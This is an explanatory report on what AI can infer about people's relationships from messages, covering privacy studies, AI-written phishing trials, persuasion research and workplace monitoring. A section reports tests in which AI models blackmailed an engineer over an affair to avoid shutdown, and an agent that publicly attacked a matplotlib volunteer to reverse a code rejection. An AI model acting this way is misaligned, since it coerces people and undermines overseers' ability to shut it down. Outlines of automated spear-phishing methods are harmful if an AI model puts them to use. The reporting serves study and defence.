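Privacy researchers study what a model can conclude about people from material that companies and AI assistants can already access, such as forum posts, phone contents and chat histories. Relationships are usually one category among several, alongside health, money and religion, so the overall accuracy figures in these studies don't measure relationship inference separately.

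### From observations to conclusions

A profiling system can first extract observations, which are facts the user stated, and then derive conclusions the user didn't state. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks ChatGPT to help her write a sick leave request to her manager. The system extracts from her messages that she is writing to her manager, woke up with a fever again, and can send a client handoff that night. It then concludes that she may have an ongoing health problem and may feel pressure to work while ill. It could also infer her role at work and the nature of her relationship with her manager, although she described neither.

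The employee's offer to do client work with a fever could mean that her manager is demanding or that she is conscientious, and the system has only her side of the story. The manager has typed nothing into ChatGPT, but the employee's profile could now include a guess about how the manager treats staff.

Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer to show people what a model could conclude from their own ChatGPT histories. A small model extracts observations from each chat. A stronger one combines them with related observations from earlier chats, derives conclusions and gives each a confidence score. It also scores how sensitive each conclusion is, using questions based on contextual integrity: what type of information it is, what setting it came from, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm disclosure could do. The system then merges duplicate conclusions and revises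 conflicting ones.

The system read 3,746 messages from 18 people, at most four from any one chat. It extracted 9,973 observations and derived 7,395 conclusions, about two conclusions per message.

### Reddit comments

Researchers had long tried to infer age or gender from writing, but early privacy research on large language models mostly examined whether the models repeat personal details from their training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) started the current line of work by testing what a model can infer about the writer of a text it is given. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

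The team collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the comments and labelled as many of eight attributes as they could: age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. The main test used the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these labels, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. For relationship status, its first guess matched 91.5%.

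That last figure is less relevant to relationship inference than it looks. Relationship status, such as being married, describes one person, not how two people in a conversation are related. It was also mostly easy to spot, as the readers put 150 of their 168 relationship labels in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The correct answers came from people who had read the same comments, so the test measures how well GPT-4 agreed with careful readers when the comments revealed something. It would probably do worse on a random Reddit user who had revealed less.

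Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while following hidden instructions to find out where users lived and their age and sex. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time, although GPT-4 also played the users. Later studies have moved from public comments to more private material, including phone data, direct messages and the emails that assistants write for their users.

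### Contacts, calendars and photos

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues had 465 adults in the United States install PRIVA-SEE, an app that imitates what an advertising company might do with access to someone's phone. The app read up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar events and reminders, the phone's current location and 10 photos. It did not read message histories, so the study doesn't test what a model can infer from conversation. The app had access to messages only when a photo happened to be a screenshot of a chat. From one such screenshot, it inferred that someone was romantically interested in the user.

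One model from Meta's Llama family analysed the text and another analysed the photos. The app kept each contact's name, area code and organisation, because people often use the organisation field to note how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder". A further step picked five conclusions to show each participant, favouring those that seemed sensitive, specific and accurate.

Of the conclusions, 11.3% were about romantic, family or social relationships, and 23.9% concerned "the user or someone close to them". One calendar entry consisted of a name and the word "Ultrasound", and the participant summarised the app's conclusion as "my sister in law is pregnant". Other conclusions mentioned a relative's cancer and a child's genetic condition.

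Participants rated 48.8% of all the conclusions fully accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. These figures cover everything from income to religion, so they don't show how often the app was right about relationships. Vague wording probably raised the ratings. For example, "You or someone close to you has a medical condition related to rheumatoid arthritis" is true if any friend or relative has one. Radway and colleagues didn't test how many participants would have accepted statements drawn from a stranger's phone.

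In 11.9% of the errors, the conclusion was true of somebody else. The app inferred from photos that one participant had a connection to a horse, but the person in the photos was her daughter. Another participant said the high income the app attributed to her was her husband's. These are partly failures of relationship inference, since the system found a real fact but misjudged whose it was. Such errors may not matter to advertisers, because a mother might well buy riding boots for her daughter.

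Radway and colleagues argue that a large company with more data, more computing power and models trained for the purpose would get better results. This is plausible, particularly since both Llama models were already old by 2026. A company with access to messages would also have the evidence about relationships that PRIVA-SEE lacked.

### Whom users would let see the conclusions

The 18 people who tried the Reflective Layer were regular ChatGPT users. Each picked one conclusion from each of six categories, and the system added the most sensitive remaining one in each category. The system had drawn only one conclusion about relationships for one person, so the study has 215 ratings, 35 of them about relationships.

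Participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be with each conclusion being used in three ways: by the AI platform to improve later conversations, by advertisers to choose advertisements, and by other companies' tools when acting on the person's behalf.

| Conclusions about | AI platform | Advertisers | Other companies' tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
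| All six categories | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |

Participants were most restrictive about relationships and most permissive about interests. In every row, comfort was more than a point lower for advertisers than for the platform. This fits contextual integrity, since the information stayed the same and only its recipient and use changed. The study can't separate the effects of recipient and use, because each recipient was paired with its own use. The sample was also small, fairly young and very familiar with AI.

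Participants were generally more curious than upset. On average, they rated their comfort with the system having drawn a conclusion at 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They were least comfortable with conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.74. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

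Some errors arose because chat histories include material that isn't about the user. The system treated the contents of pasted documents as facts about the user, and it attributed to one participant things that another person had typed on a shared account. If a system made the same mistake with a pasted family chat, it could identify someone else's mother as the user's.

### What an assistant's reply reveals

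Even if a platform never sells its conclusions about a user, its assistant can reveal them by acting on them. Suppose a user has diabetes, and their assistant replies for them to a colleague who is arranging a work trip. If the assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the colleague can guess the condition even though the reply never mentions diabetes.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, measured how often this happens. They wrote memories for 10 invented users, each with 27 ordinary statements, and added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute. Assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, transport, meals and scheduling. The privacy scores include only tasks that an assistant could complete properly without acting on the sensitive records. Another model, which couldn't see the memories, read each reply and made up to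 three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Some guesses will be right by luck, so the team subtracted those:

leakage = share guessed correctly with the sensitive records − share guessed correctly without them

They compared this with direct disclosure, which means that the reply contained the name of the attribute or a synonym. The table shows both with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the assistant not to overshare:

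| Assistant | Ordinary prompt: named | Ordinary prompt: guessed | Privacy prompt: named | Privacy prompt: guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, a search for forbidden words in GPT-6.1 Sol's replies would find nothing wrong, but the other model could still guess the attribute in a quarter of cases. With the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning from low to high cut direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but correct first guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

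These are worst-case figures. The assistant wrote five replies in each case, and the case counted as a leak if any one of them was revealing. The guessing model was also prompted to look for private attributes, unlike a hotel clerk reading one email.

The ten attributes were health conditions, religions and money problems. Huang and colleagues didn't test relationships, so the percentages can't be applied to them, but the same thing could happen with relationships. If Moira's assistant told the personnel department that Colin needs Friday off for Alfie's play, the department would learn that Moira knows about Colin's family and might reasonably guess that the two are friends.

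### People who never consented

An inference about a relationship concerns at least two people, but often only one of them has agreed to the analysis. The teenagers who gave their Instagram messages to Ding and colleagues had consented, and so had the parents or guardians of those under 18. But the teenagers wrote only 31.6% of the 2.4 million messages. The other 1.65 million came from 7,970 people who hadn't joined the study.

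In one version of the method, the models took notes on each participant's most informative conversations before predicting anything. The notes included a guess at whether the other person was a close friend, romantic partner, relative, classmate or acquaintance, and the reason for that guess. Ding and colleagues took precautions that people usually skip when they paste a group chat into a chatbot. Software removed names and other identifying details, the models ran inside a secure system, and no researcher read the messages.

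Conversations can also expose people who took no part in them. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who hasn't agreed to the analysis. Moira's mother is in the same position as Carol, because the thread about the slides mentions her hospital stay.

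Researchers call this interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well assistants protect other people's information, lists more ways one person can expose another's information, such as uploading a contact list or using AI to generate meeting notes. It also cites the case of a journalist who sought help with an article by giving a chatbot WhatsApp messages that contained other people's information. In *Applying NLP to iMessages* (Gerber and Cooperman, 2025), a student project, three students supplied archives of more than 400,000 messages each. The paper describes the students' consent, but not that of the people who had written to them.

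Refusing to use such services therefore gives a person limited protection. The median teenager in Ding and colleagues' study had exchanged messages with 48 people over about two years. Suppose Colin also has 48 correspondents, and each has a 1% chance of connecting their messages to a profiling service, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ = 38%

If 5% of people use the service, the chance rises to 91%. Friends often adopt the same apps, so real figures would differ, but a service doesn't need many users to reach most people.

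Requiring everyone's consent would create other problems, since a woman who wants advice about threatening messages from her partner can't be expected to ask the partner first. People also have a reasonable claim to search, sort and get help with their own correspondence. Contextual integrity gives a more workable test, which is whether the new use fits the norms under which the other person wrote. Colin would probably not object if Moira asked an assistant how to word a kind reply to him, but he might well object if the assistant's maker recorded that he depends on his manager's friendship and let advertisers use the record.

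### The comparison with gossip

People have always drawn conclusions about each other's relationships and passed them on. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly argues that the risk in the Reddit study is not unique to language models, because people can make the same inferences and the models only speed them up.

Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling their 520 profiles, or 13 minutes each. They estimate that a model does the work 240 times faster, which would be about three seconds per profile, and at a hundredth of the cost. A company could afford to have a model search a million customers' messages for people who had just separated from a partner, which hardly anyone would pay a person to do. The customers would have no reason to suspect that their messages had been read.

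Gossip also usually travels among people who know the pair. Somebody may point out that the supposed lovers are cousins, and the rumour may get back to the pair so that they can deny it. People who know better may never see a mistaken entry in an advertising profile. Gossip can still do serious harm, and its long history doesn't make every instance acceptable. Under contextual integrity, it would be wrong for a friend to repeat a confidence to someone's employer.

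The comparison is more convincing when an assistant guesses that Colin is a friend, suggests a warmer reply and keeps no record of the guess, because a friend looking over Moira's shoulder would do much the same. The stronger privacy objections are to storing such guesses, combining them and sharing them with people outside the conversation.

### Whether users can foresee an inference

People can only guard against an inference if they realise that a text allows it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could recognise such inferences. Participants read invented online comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes from them. Each comment revealed one attribute, though participants didn't know that. On average, they recognised it 48% of the time. Picking ratings at random would have been right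 40% of the time, because two of the five ratings counted as "likely".

Participants recognised relationship status more than 60% of the time, compared with only 21% for occupation. Relationship status may be easier to foresee because people reveal it with words such as "my wife". The study didn't cover subtler cues, such as who asks whom for permission, which are probably harder for a writer to notice.

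Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gave credit for ruling out the wrong attributes:

score = ½ × (1 if the participant recognised the right attribute, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the other seven correctly ruled out)

The average was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers. But a participant who answered "unlikely" to everything would have scored 0.50, so the result is weaker evidence of skill than that comparison suggests. The participants also knew they were looking for privacy risks, unlike most people typing a message.

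Seeing real conclusions drawn from their own data can change how people feel about sharing it. After using PRIVA-SEE, participants were less comfortable letting apps see their contacts, calendars, photos and location, and 52% said they would handle permissions differently. The study did not measure whether they did.

### Rewriting and other defences

Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. Participants' rewrites worked 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT when it was given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, found something to change in 78% of the comments. Among those, it blocked the inference in 24% when it used placeholders and in 12% when it used more general words.

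Participants mostly paraphrased, which often left the revealing detail in place. In a comment about how doing an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally", deleting "career-wise" made no difference, but changing "MBA" to "my degree" worked. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked in about 27 of 74 cases, replacing a detail with something more general in 16 of 24, and deliberately vague wording in 10 of 14. The researchers had tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in the sample, so these figures are useful for comparing strategies but are higher than the actual success rates.

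One comment mentioned travel photos taken by "my wife". When Rescriber replaced the phrase with a placeholder, the model no longer inferred that the writer was married. When Rescriber replaced it with "a family member", the model still inferred this correctly, partly because people who mention family are often at an age when marriage is common. This inference depends more on a base rate than on a clue in the text, and no rewrite can stop a model from using base rates. Wang and colleagues counted the rewrite as a failure. A control like the one Huang and colleagues used would show how many failures were of this kind.

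A relationship is harder to hide by rewriting messages. Moira could delete "I've signed off your Friday", but Colin's replies would still show who had asked for what, and she can't edit the copy on his phone. She also can't remove every cue to their relationship and still send him a message that makes sense.

Automatic anonymisation has similar limits. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates and words such as "husband" from the Reddit comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Its accuracy dropped by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels but only 8 on the hardest, because the tool removed stated facts and left subtler cues. They didn't test relationship status this way. Huang and colleagues found that deleting the name of a sensitive attribute from an assistant's memories hardly changed how often it leaked under the privacy prompt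 (20.6% of first guesses were right, compared with 21.0%), since the assistant still acted on the remaining details.

One study suggests giving an assistant only the memories it needs for the task, having a separate model check its replies for revealing details, and asking the user before sending anything risky. Radway and colleagues want phones to explain, when an app asks for access, what the app could infer. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users see the evidence for each conclusion, correct or reject the conclusion, limit who can use it, and set it to expire. None of the three studies tested how well these proposals would work.

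Most of them also rely on the user to decide. Colin can't correct a conclusion in Moira's account, and he may not know that it exists. Measures that don't depend on her looking after his interests would protect him more, such as withholding memories that a task doesn't need or deleting conclusions when a task is finished. One of the Reflective Layer's users suggested something similar for their own benefit, that ChatGPT should use some conclusions within a single chat and then forget them.

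## Experiments on manipulation that exploits relationships

A guess about a relationship can also help someone deceive or pressure the people in it. Anyone who read Moira and Colin's thread would know that Colin answers her late at night and does what she asks. He would probably comply more readily with a fraudster pretending to be Moira than with a stranger.

AI could make this kind of manipulation much more common only if knowing whom people trust, obey or fear makes deception work better, language models make that knowledge easy to collect and use, and the models' guesses from conversations are accurate enough to be worth acting on. Experiments have mostly tested the first two conditions, using relationships and personal facts that people had stated themselves.

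### Messages that seemed to come from friends

The clearest evidence that relationships help a deceiver predates today's language models. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes a harmless phishing attack that the team ran on Indiana University students in April 2005. Phishing means posing as someone trustworthy to get passwords or other sensitive information. The team used a simple program to collect tens of thousands of friendships from social network sites, then forged emails from one friend to another. A control group got the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

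The link in the email led to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university password. The team checked whether each password was valid through the university's login system, without storing it. Of the 487 students whose email appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) whose email came from a stranger.

Only the apparent sender differed, so the gap of 56 percentage points is strong evidence that a known sender matters. It doesn't show which part of the relationship mattered, because the recipients recognised their friends' names and presumably also trusted those friends. Messages from people they recognised but weren't close to, such as classmates, would have helped to separate familiarity from trust.

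The apparent sender's gender also mattered, at least for men. Men entered their password 68% of the time when the message seemed to come from a woman and 53% when it seemed to come from a man. For women, the figures were 76% and 78%. Some of the men may have been romantically interested in the apparent sender, but the social network sites listed every tie as a friend.

Jagatic and colleagues illustrate obedience with a test at the West Point military academy, in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from a fictitious colonel. They mention no comparison group. Cadets might have clicked nearly as often if the email had come from a clerk, so the test doesn't show how much the colonel's rank contributed.

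The program in the Indiana experiment copied friendships that the students had published themselves, though many students thought the researchers had hacked their email or read their address books. The experiment is therefore evidence about stated relationships. It also comes from one campus more than 20 years ago, when phishing was less familiar.

### Targeted phishing written by AI

In 2005 it was already easy to collect data on who was friends with whom, but writing a different believable message for each person took time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do all the work of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. Their tool searched the web for each target, wrote a profile of their projects, interests and colleagues, and used it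 to compose an email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants.

The team randomly divided 101 people into four groups. Of those sent the fully automated emails, 54% clicked a link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails written with some human help and 12% for an adapted spam message.

The trial suggests that AI can match experts, but it is only weak evidence that personal details help. The experts sent their whole group one email, offering a research collaboration that would suit most students and researchers, and it did as well as AI emails based on individual profiles. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on a rate of 54% is around 20 points, so the trial could have missed a considerable difference in either direction. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they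 were probably more willing to click.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. Software searched the web for each employee's email address, and small language models summarised the first five results into profiles containing names, interests and institutions. The models then wrote each employee an email from an invented outsider, such as a conference organiser. None of the emails pretended to come from someone the recipient knew.

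Overall, 10.0% of people clicked on the emails that AI had personalised, compared with 3.7% for a generic email by AI and 4.1% for one by people. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. However, only people with public information online could get a personalised email, while most of those who got a generic one had no such information. The results by group allow a fairer comparison:

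| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 5.9%, so personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.7. Even that factor is approximate, because each generic rate in those groups comes from only about 100 people. The emails also differed in subject, since one generic email was about a password and the other about a survey, while the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations.

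The people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised email. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used fewer specific details when given longer profiles, which made the emails vaguer. More information about a person, including their relationships, therefore doesn't always produce a more convincing message.

A researcher who had the same kind of information and spent seven minutes on each email persuaded 24 of 99 recipients (24.2%) to click. The models in the trial were small enough to run on one graphics card and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might use the same facts better. They were faster and cheaper than the researcher, taking about 45 seconds and three US cents per email.

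AI can help defenders too. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the Braunschweig trial. Jagatic and colleagues suggested digitally signed email, which would let recipients check who sent a message. This could stop a fraudster from posing as Moira by forging her address, however much the fraudster knew about her and Colin.

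### A coworker's name

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, came closer to testing the value of a relationship. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details of their jobs, including the first name of a coworker and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote phishing emails using increasing amounts of this information. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it:

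| Information available to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The coworker and project produced the largest single increase in both columns. Because the two always appeared together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

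When GPT-4o had a coworker's name, it also chose how to use it. In 300 of these 358 emails, it wrote as another named person who mentioned the coworker. Participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of those 300. The published percentages imply that they would have opened it in only 12 of the other 58 (21%), which either came from a department or didn't mention the coworker. This might mean that a mutual acquaintance makes a message more believable. But GPT-4o may have used that approach for the jobs where it was most plausible, and Francia and colleagues treat the comparison as only descriptive.

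The participants knew that every email was fake and no link was active. People who say in a survey that they would open the link might behave differently with a full inbox and a deadline. The participants had also told the researchers about the coworker, so the model didn't have to infer that the two knew each other.

### When a wrong guess backfires

Participants in the same survey became suspicious when details didn't fit. For example, one person received an email telling them to bring lesson plans, although their job didn't involve any. Similarly, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

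Whether an inferred relationship is worth using therefore depends on how often the inference is right. If a generic message succeeds at rate g, a message based on a correct guess at rate r, and a message based on a wrong guess at rate w, guessing pays when the share of correct guesses is higher than:

(g − w) ÷ (r − w)

If these rates were 6%, 10% and 3%, the guesses would have to be right more than 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%, of the time. GPT-5 mini identified the relationship type correctly in 42.6% of the recorded conversations, which would fall just short. Always guessing "friends" would have been accurate enough, without needing a model.

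This example shows how a fraudster could profit from fairly poor inferences, but also why inference might add little to a sensible assumption. The real rates are unknown and probably depend on the kind of mistake. A target might not notice a message that treats a friend as a close friend, but would notice one that treats a manager as a girlfriend. A fraudster could also act only on guesses that seemed safe, such as that someone addressed as "Hi Mum" is the sender's mother.

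### Changing people's minds

Phishing needs one quick action. Other experiments have tested whether personal information helps a model change somebody's opinion, and their results appear to conflict.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives the advantage as 81.2% higher odds of persuasion, which would raise a 50% chance of persuading someone to 64%.

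*Sensed but Not Told* also cites large studies in which tailoring messages to individuals added little to a strong generic prompt. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which analysed 91,000 conversations, points to factual claims as a more important influence. Prompting models to use information made them 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points.

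Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Suppose human debaters shift opinions by 4 points, a model without personal information by 7, and the same model with it by 7.5. The informed model then has a 3.5-point advantage over people but only a 0.5-point advantage over the uninformed model. The comparison with human debaters combines the benefit of personal information with any advantage GPT-4 already had without it. Comparing tailored and generic messages from the same model isolates the effect of personal information. A strong generic message also leaves less room for improvement.

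Smaller experiments have also given mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in only one of two studies. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated a language model. The model did better than fixed arguments written by humans when it combined personal information with invented statistics, so its advantage can't be attributed to personal information alone.

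These experiments used information such as age, politics or personality, not relationships. A relationship might help in a different way, by changing who seems to be asking. In the Indiana experiment, the friend's message contained no better argument than the stranger's. So a fraudster might still benefit from knowing the name of someone's manager, even though knowing a person's age didn't help a model win a political argument.

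### Blackmail in a simulated company

AI models can also use what they learn about a person's relationships as leverage. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails. The emails revealed that the engineer about to shut the model down was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic described the set-up as "extremely contrived".

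The test measured whether models would use the affair, not how well they could detect one. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, so it must have recognised it in at least that many. Models reading recorded conversations did far worse at naming relationships, which suggests that the fictional emails made the affair fairly plain. The model mainly had to infer that the engineer would fear exposure, which takes only common knowledge about marriage. No real person received the threats, so the test is no evidence of how well such pressure would work.

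According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the earlier blackmail largely to gaps in safety training. That training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and didn't prepare the model to act on its own with access to a company's email. They think the model then treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might.

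Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations only reduced the rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users with ethical dilemmas got thoughtful advice, worked equally well.

A rate near zero is weaker evidence of a general improvement if the model was trained on similar tests. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling this one, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in less familiar situations. Anthropic didn't train any other released model on those scenarios, so the later models' results are better evidence.

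An AI system has also pressured someone outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose code was rejected by a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. The agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to try to get the decision reversed. It used the volunteer's reputation as leverage, and the paper doesn't mention any use of the volunteer's relationships.

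### What fraud statistics can show

Fraudsters exploited relationships long before they had language models. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals commonly impersonate executives or suppliers. Reported losses came to $3 billion, or about $121,000 per complaint, although a few very large cases may account for much of the total. The figures don't separate these two kinds of impersonation.

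IC3 also lists $929 million in losses from confidence and romance fraud. Romance fraud usually creates a new relationship instead of exploiting an existing one, so it is a poor measure of what criminals gain by knowing whom someone already trusts. The confidence fraud figure may include some impersonation of relatives, but IC3 doesn't show how much, and such impersonation isn't a separate category among its ten costliest types of crime.

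In its report for 2025, the FBI included a section on AI for the first time. It counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. This is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses given in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), which calls the AI figure a minimum. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled them.

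According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the AI complaints cover several types of fraud, including business email compromise, romance scams and false investments. Adding the $893 million to the other figures would therefore count some losses twice. The total also doesn't show how much money criminals would have stolen without AI, or how they learned about the victim's relationships. Someone posing as a company's chief executive can usually find the executive's name on the company's website.

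### Testing inferred relationships

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a relationship that a model inferred from text. Czybik and colleagues describe the closest one, a study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues that used posts from 200 public Instagram accounts to write manipulative emails reflecting people's interests and relationships. The study didn't measure how well the emails worked on those people.

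A direct test would need participants who agreed to share their messages with one contact and to receive harmless simulated requests at some point in the following months. The contact would also have to agree. Researchers would ask both people what their relationship was, and a model would infer it from their messages. Each participant would then get one of four requests, all naming the same contact and asking for the same thing:

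- one written without any information about the relationship;
- one based on the relationship the pair had reported;
- one based on the relationship the model had inferred;
- one based on a deliberately wrong relationship.

The contact's name would appear in every request, so recognising it couldn't explain a difference between them. Comparing the first version with the second would show how much knowing the relationship helps, and comparing the first with the third would show how much inferring it helps. The last version would show how much a mistake about the relationship weakens the request. The model that writes the requests should see only a description of the relationship, not the messages. Otherwise, a request might succeed because it copies the contact's style or mentions a recent event.

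Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 7% and 10%, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the number of people in each group would have to be about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350

Four groups would need about 5,400 participants and as many willing contacts. Getting consent would also affect the result, because people who expect a simulated request will be more careful. The Indiana team avoided this by getting permission to run its attack without asking anyone first, including the 810 people whose addresses it forged. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because they didn't want to use realistic deception in real workplaces. A survey could compare the same four messages with much less risk, but it would measure only what people say they would do.

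## Monitoring by employers, governments and device makers

Fraudsters first have to get hold of people's messages, but employers, phone companies and the makers of chatbots and recording devices already have them, and police can often obtain them. Most systems now in use are designed to detect things other than relationships, such as threats, bad moods or slow work. But the data they collect could also be used to guess who is close to whom, and some of the best-tested methods for doing this don't need the content of the messages.

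### Workplace messages

An employer has little need to infer hierarchy, since it has the organisation chart. But it could learn from messages who is friends with whom, who is having an affair and whose advice people follow.

Microsoft sells Communication Compliance, which scans employees' messages for possible misconduct. Its classifiers look for discrimination, profanity, threats and targeted harassment, and for regulatory problems such as money laundering, stock manipulation and collusion. None of these categories is a relationship type. The closest is a "workplace collusion" classifier, announced in an earlier Microsoft notice, which looks for messages about concealing information or covering up a private conversation. Its flag is in effect a guess that two people share a secret, but colleagues planning a surprise party or hiding a romance might write similar messages.

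Aware, another company in this business, builds a "company social graph" that shows which teams communicate most, and continuously tracks employees' mood and toxic language, according to CNBC's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*. Aware's annual report for 2023 drew on 6.5 billion messages. 9to5Mac's *AI monitoring employees for 'thought crimes' in apps like Slack and Zoom* reports that Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, said clients see trends for groups of employees without any names. The same records could produce a graph of individuals, but Schumann describes a different product.

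In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, distinguishes listening to employees from monitoring them. Granger says that employers disclose listening and aggregate the results, while monitoring is often secret and leads to penalties. Granger adds that language models can now show how strongly people feel about an issue and what they intend. A finding that two named colleagues are close can't be aggregated, so by this definition an employer that infers such relationships is monitoring its employees.

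The same article reports that 26 Meta employees have sued the company, alleging that it scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, then used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge declined to stop the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions". The claims are unproven and concern productivity rather than relationships. If they are true, a large employer has already used message data in decisions about people's jobs.

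Employers can also read what their staff type into AI tools at work. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Microsoft's software logs every exchange with its Copilot assistant and puts copies in a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. Illingworth knew of no employer that had disciplined anyone for the contents. But an employee who asks Copilot how to deal with a difficult manager has described the relationship in her own words, so nobody would need to infer it. Privacy International's *WFH* found that Office 365 features can give an employer access to all communications on Microsoft's services without employees knowing.

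### Meetings and headsets

Meeting assistants join video calls, transcribe them and write summaries. Some also rate the participants. Read AI, for instance, advertises scores for engagement and sentiment, which are guesses about individual participants rather than the relationships between them.

In August 2025, NPR reported on a lawsuit by a man who had no account with Otter.ai, the maker of a popular meeting assistant. He alleged that Otter had recorded him in a meeting without his consent and that it used such recordings to train its software. He objected to the recording itself, regardless of whether Otter inferred anything from it.

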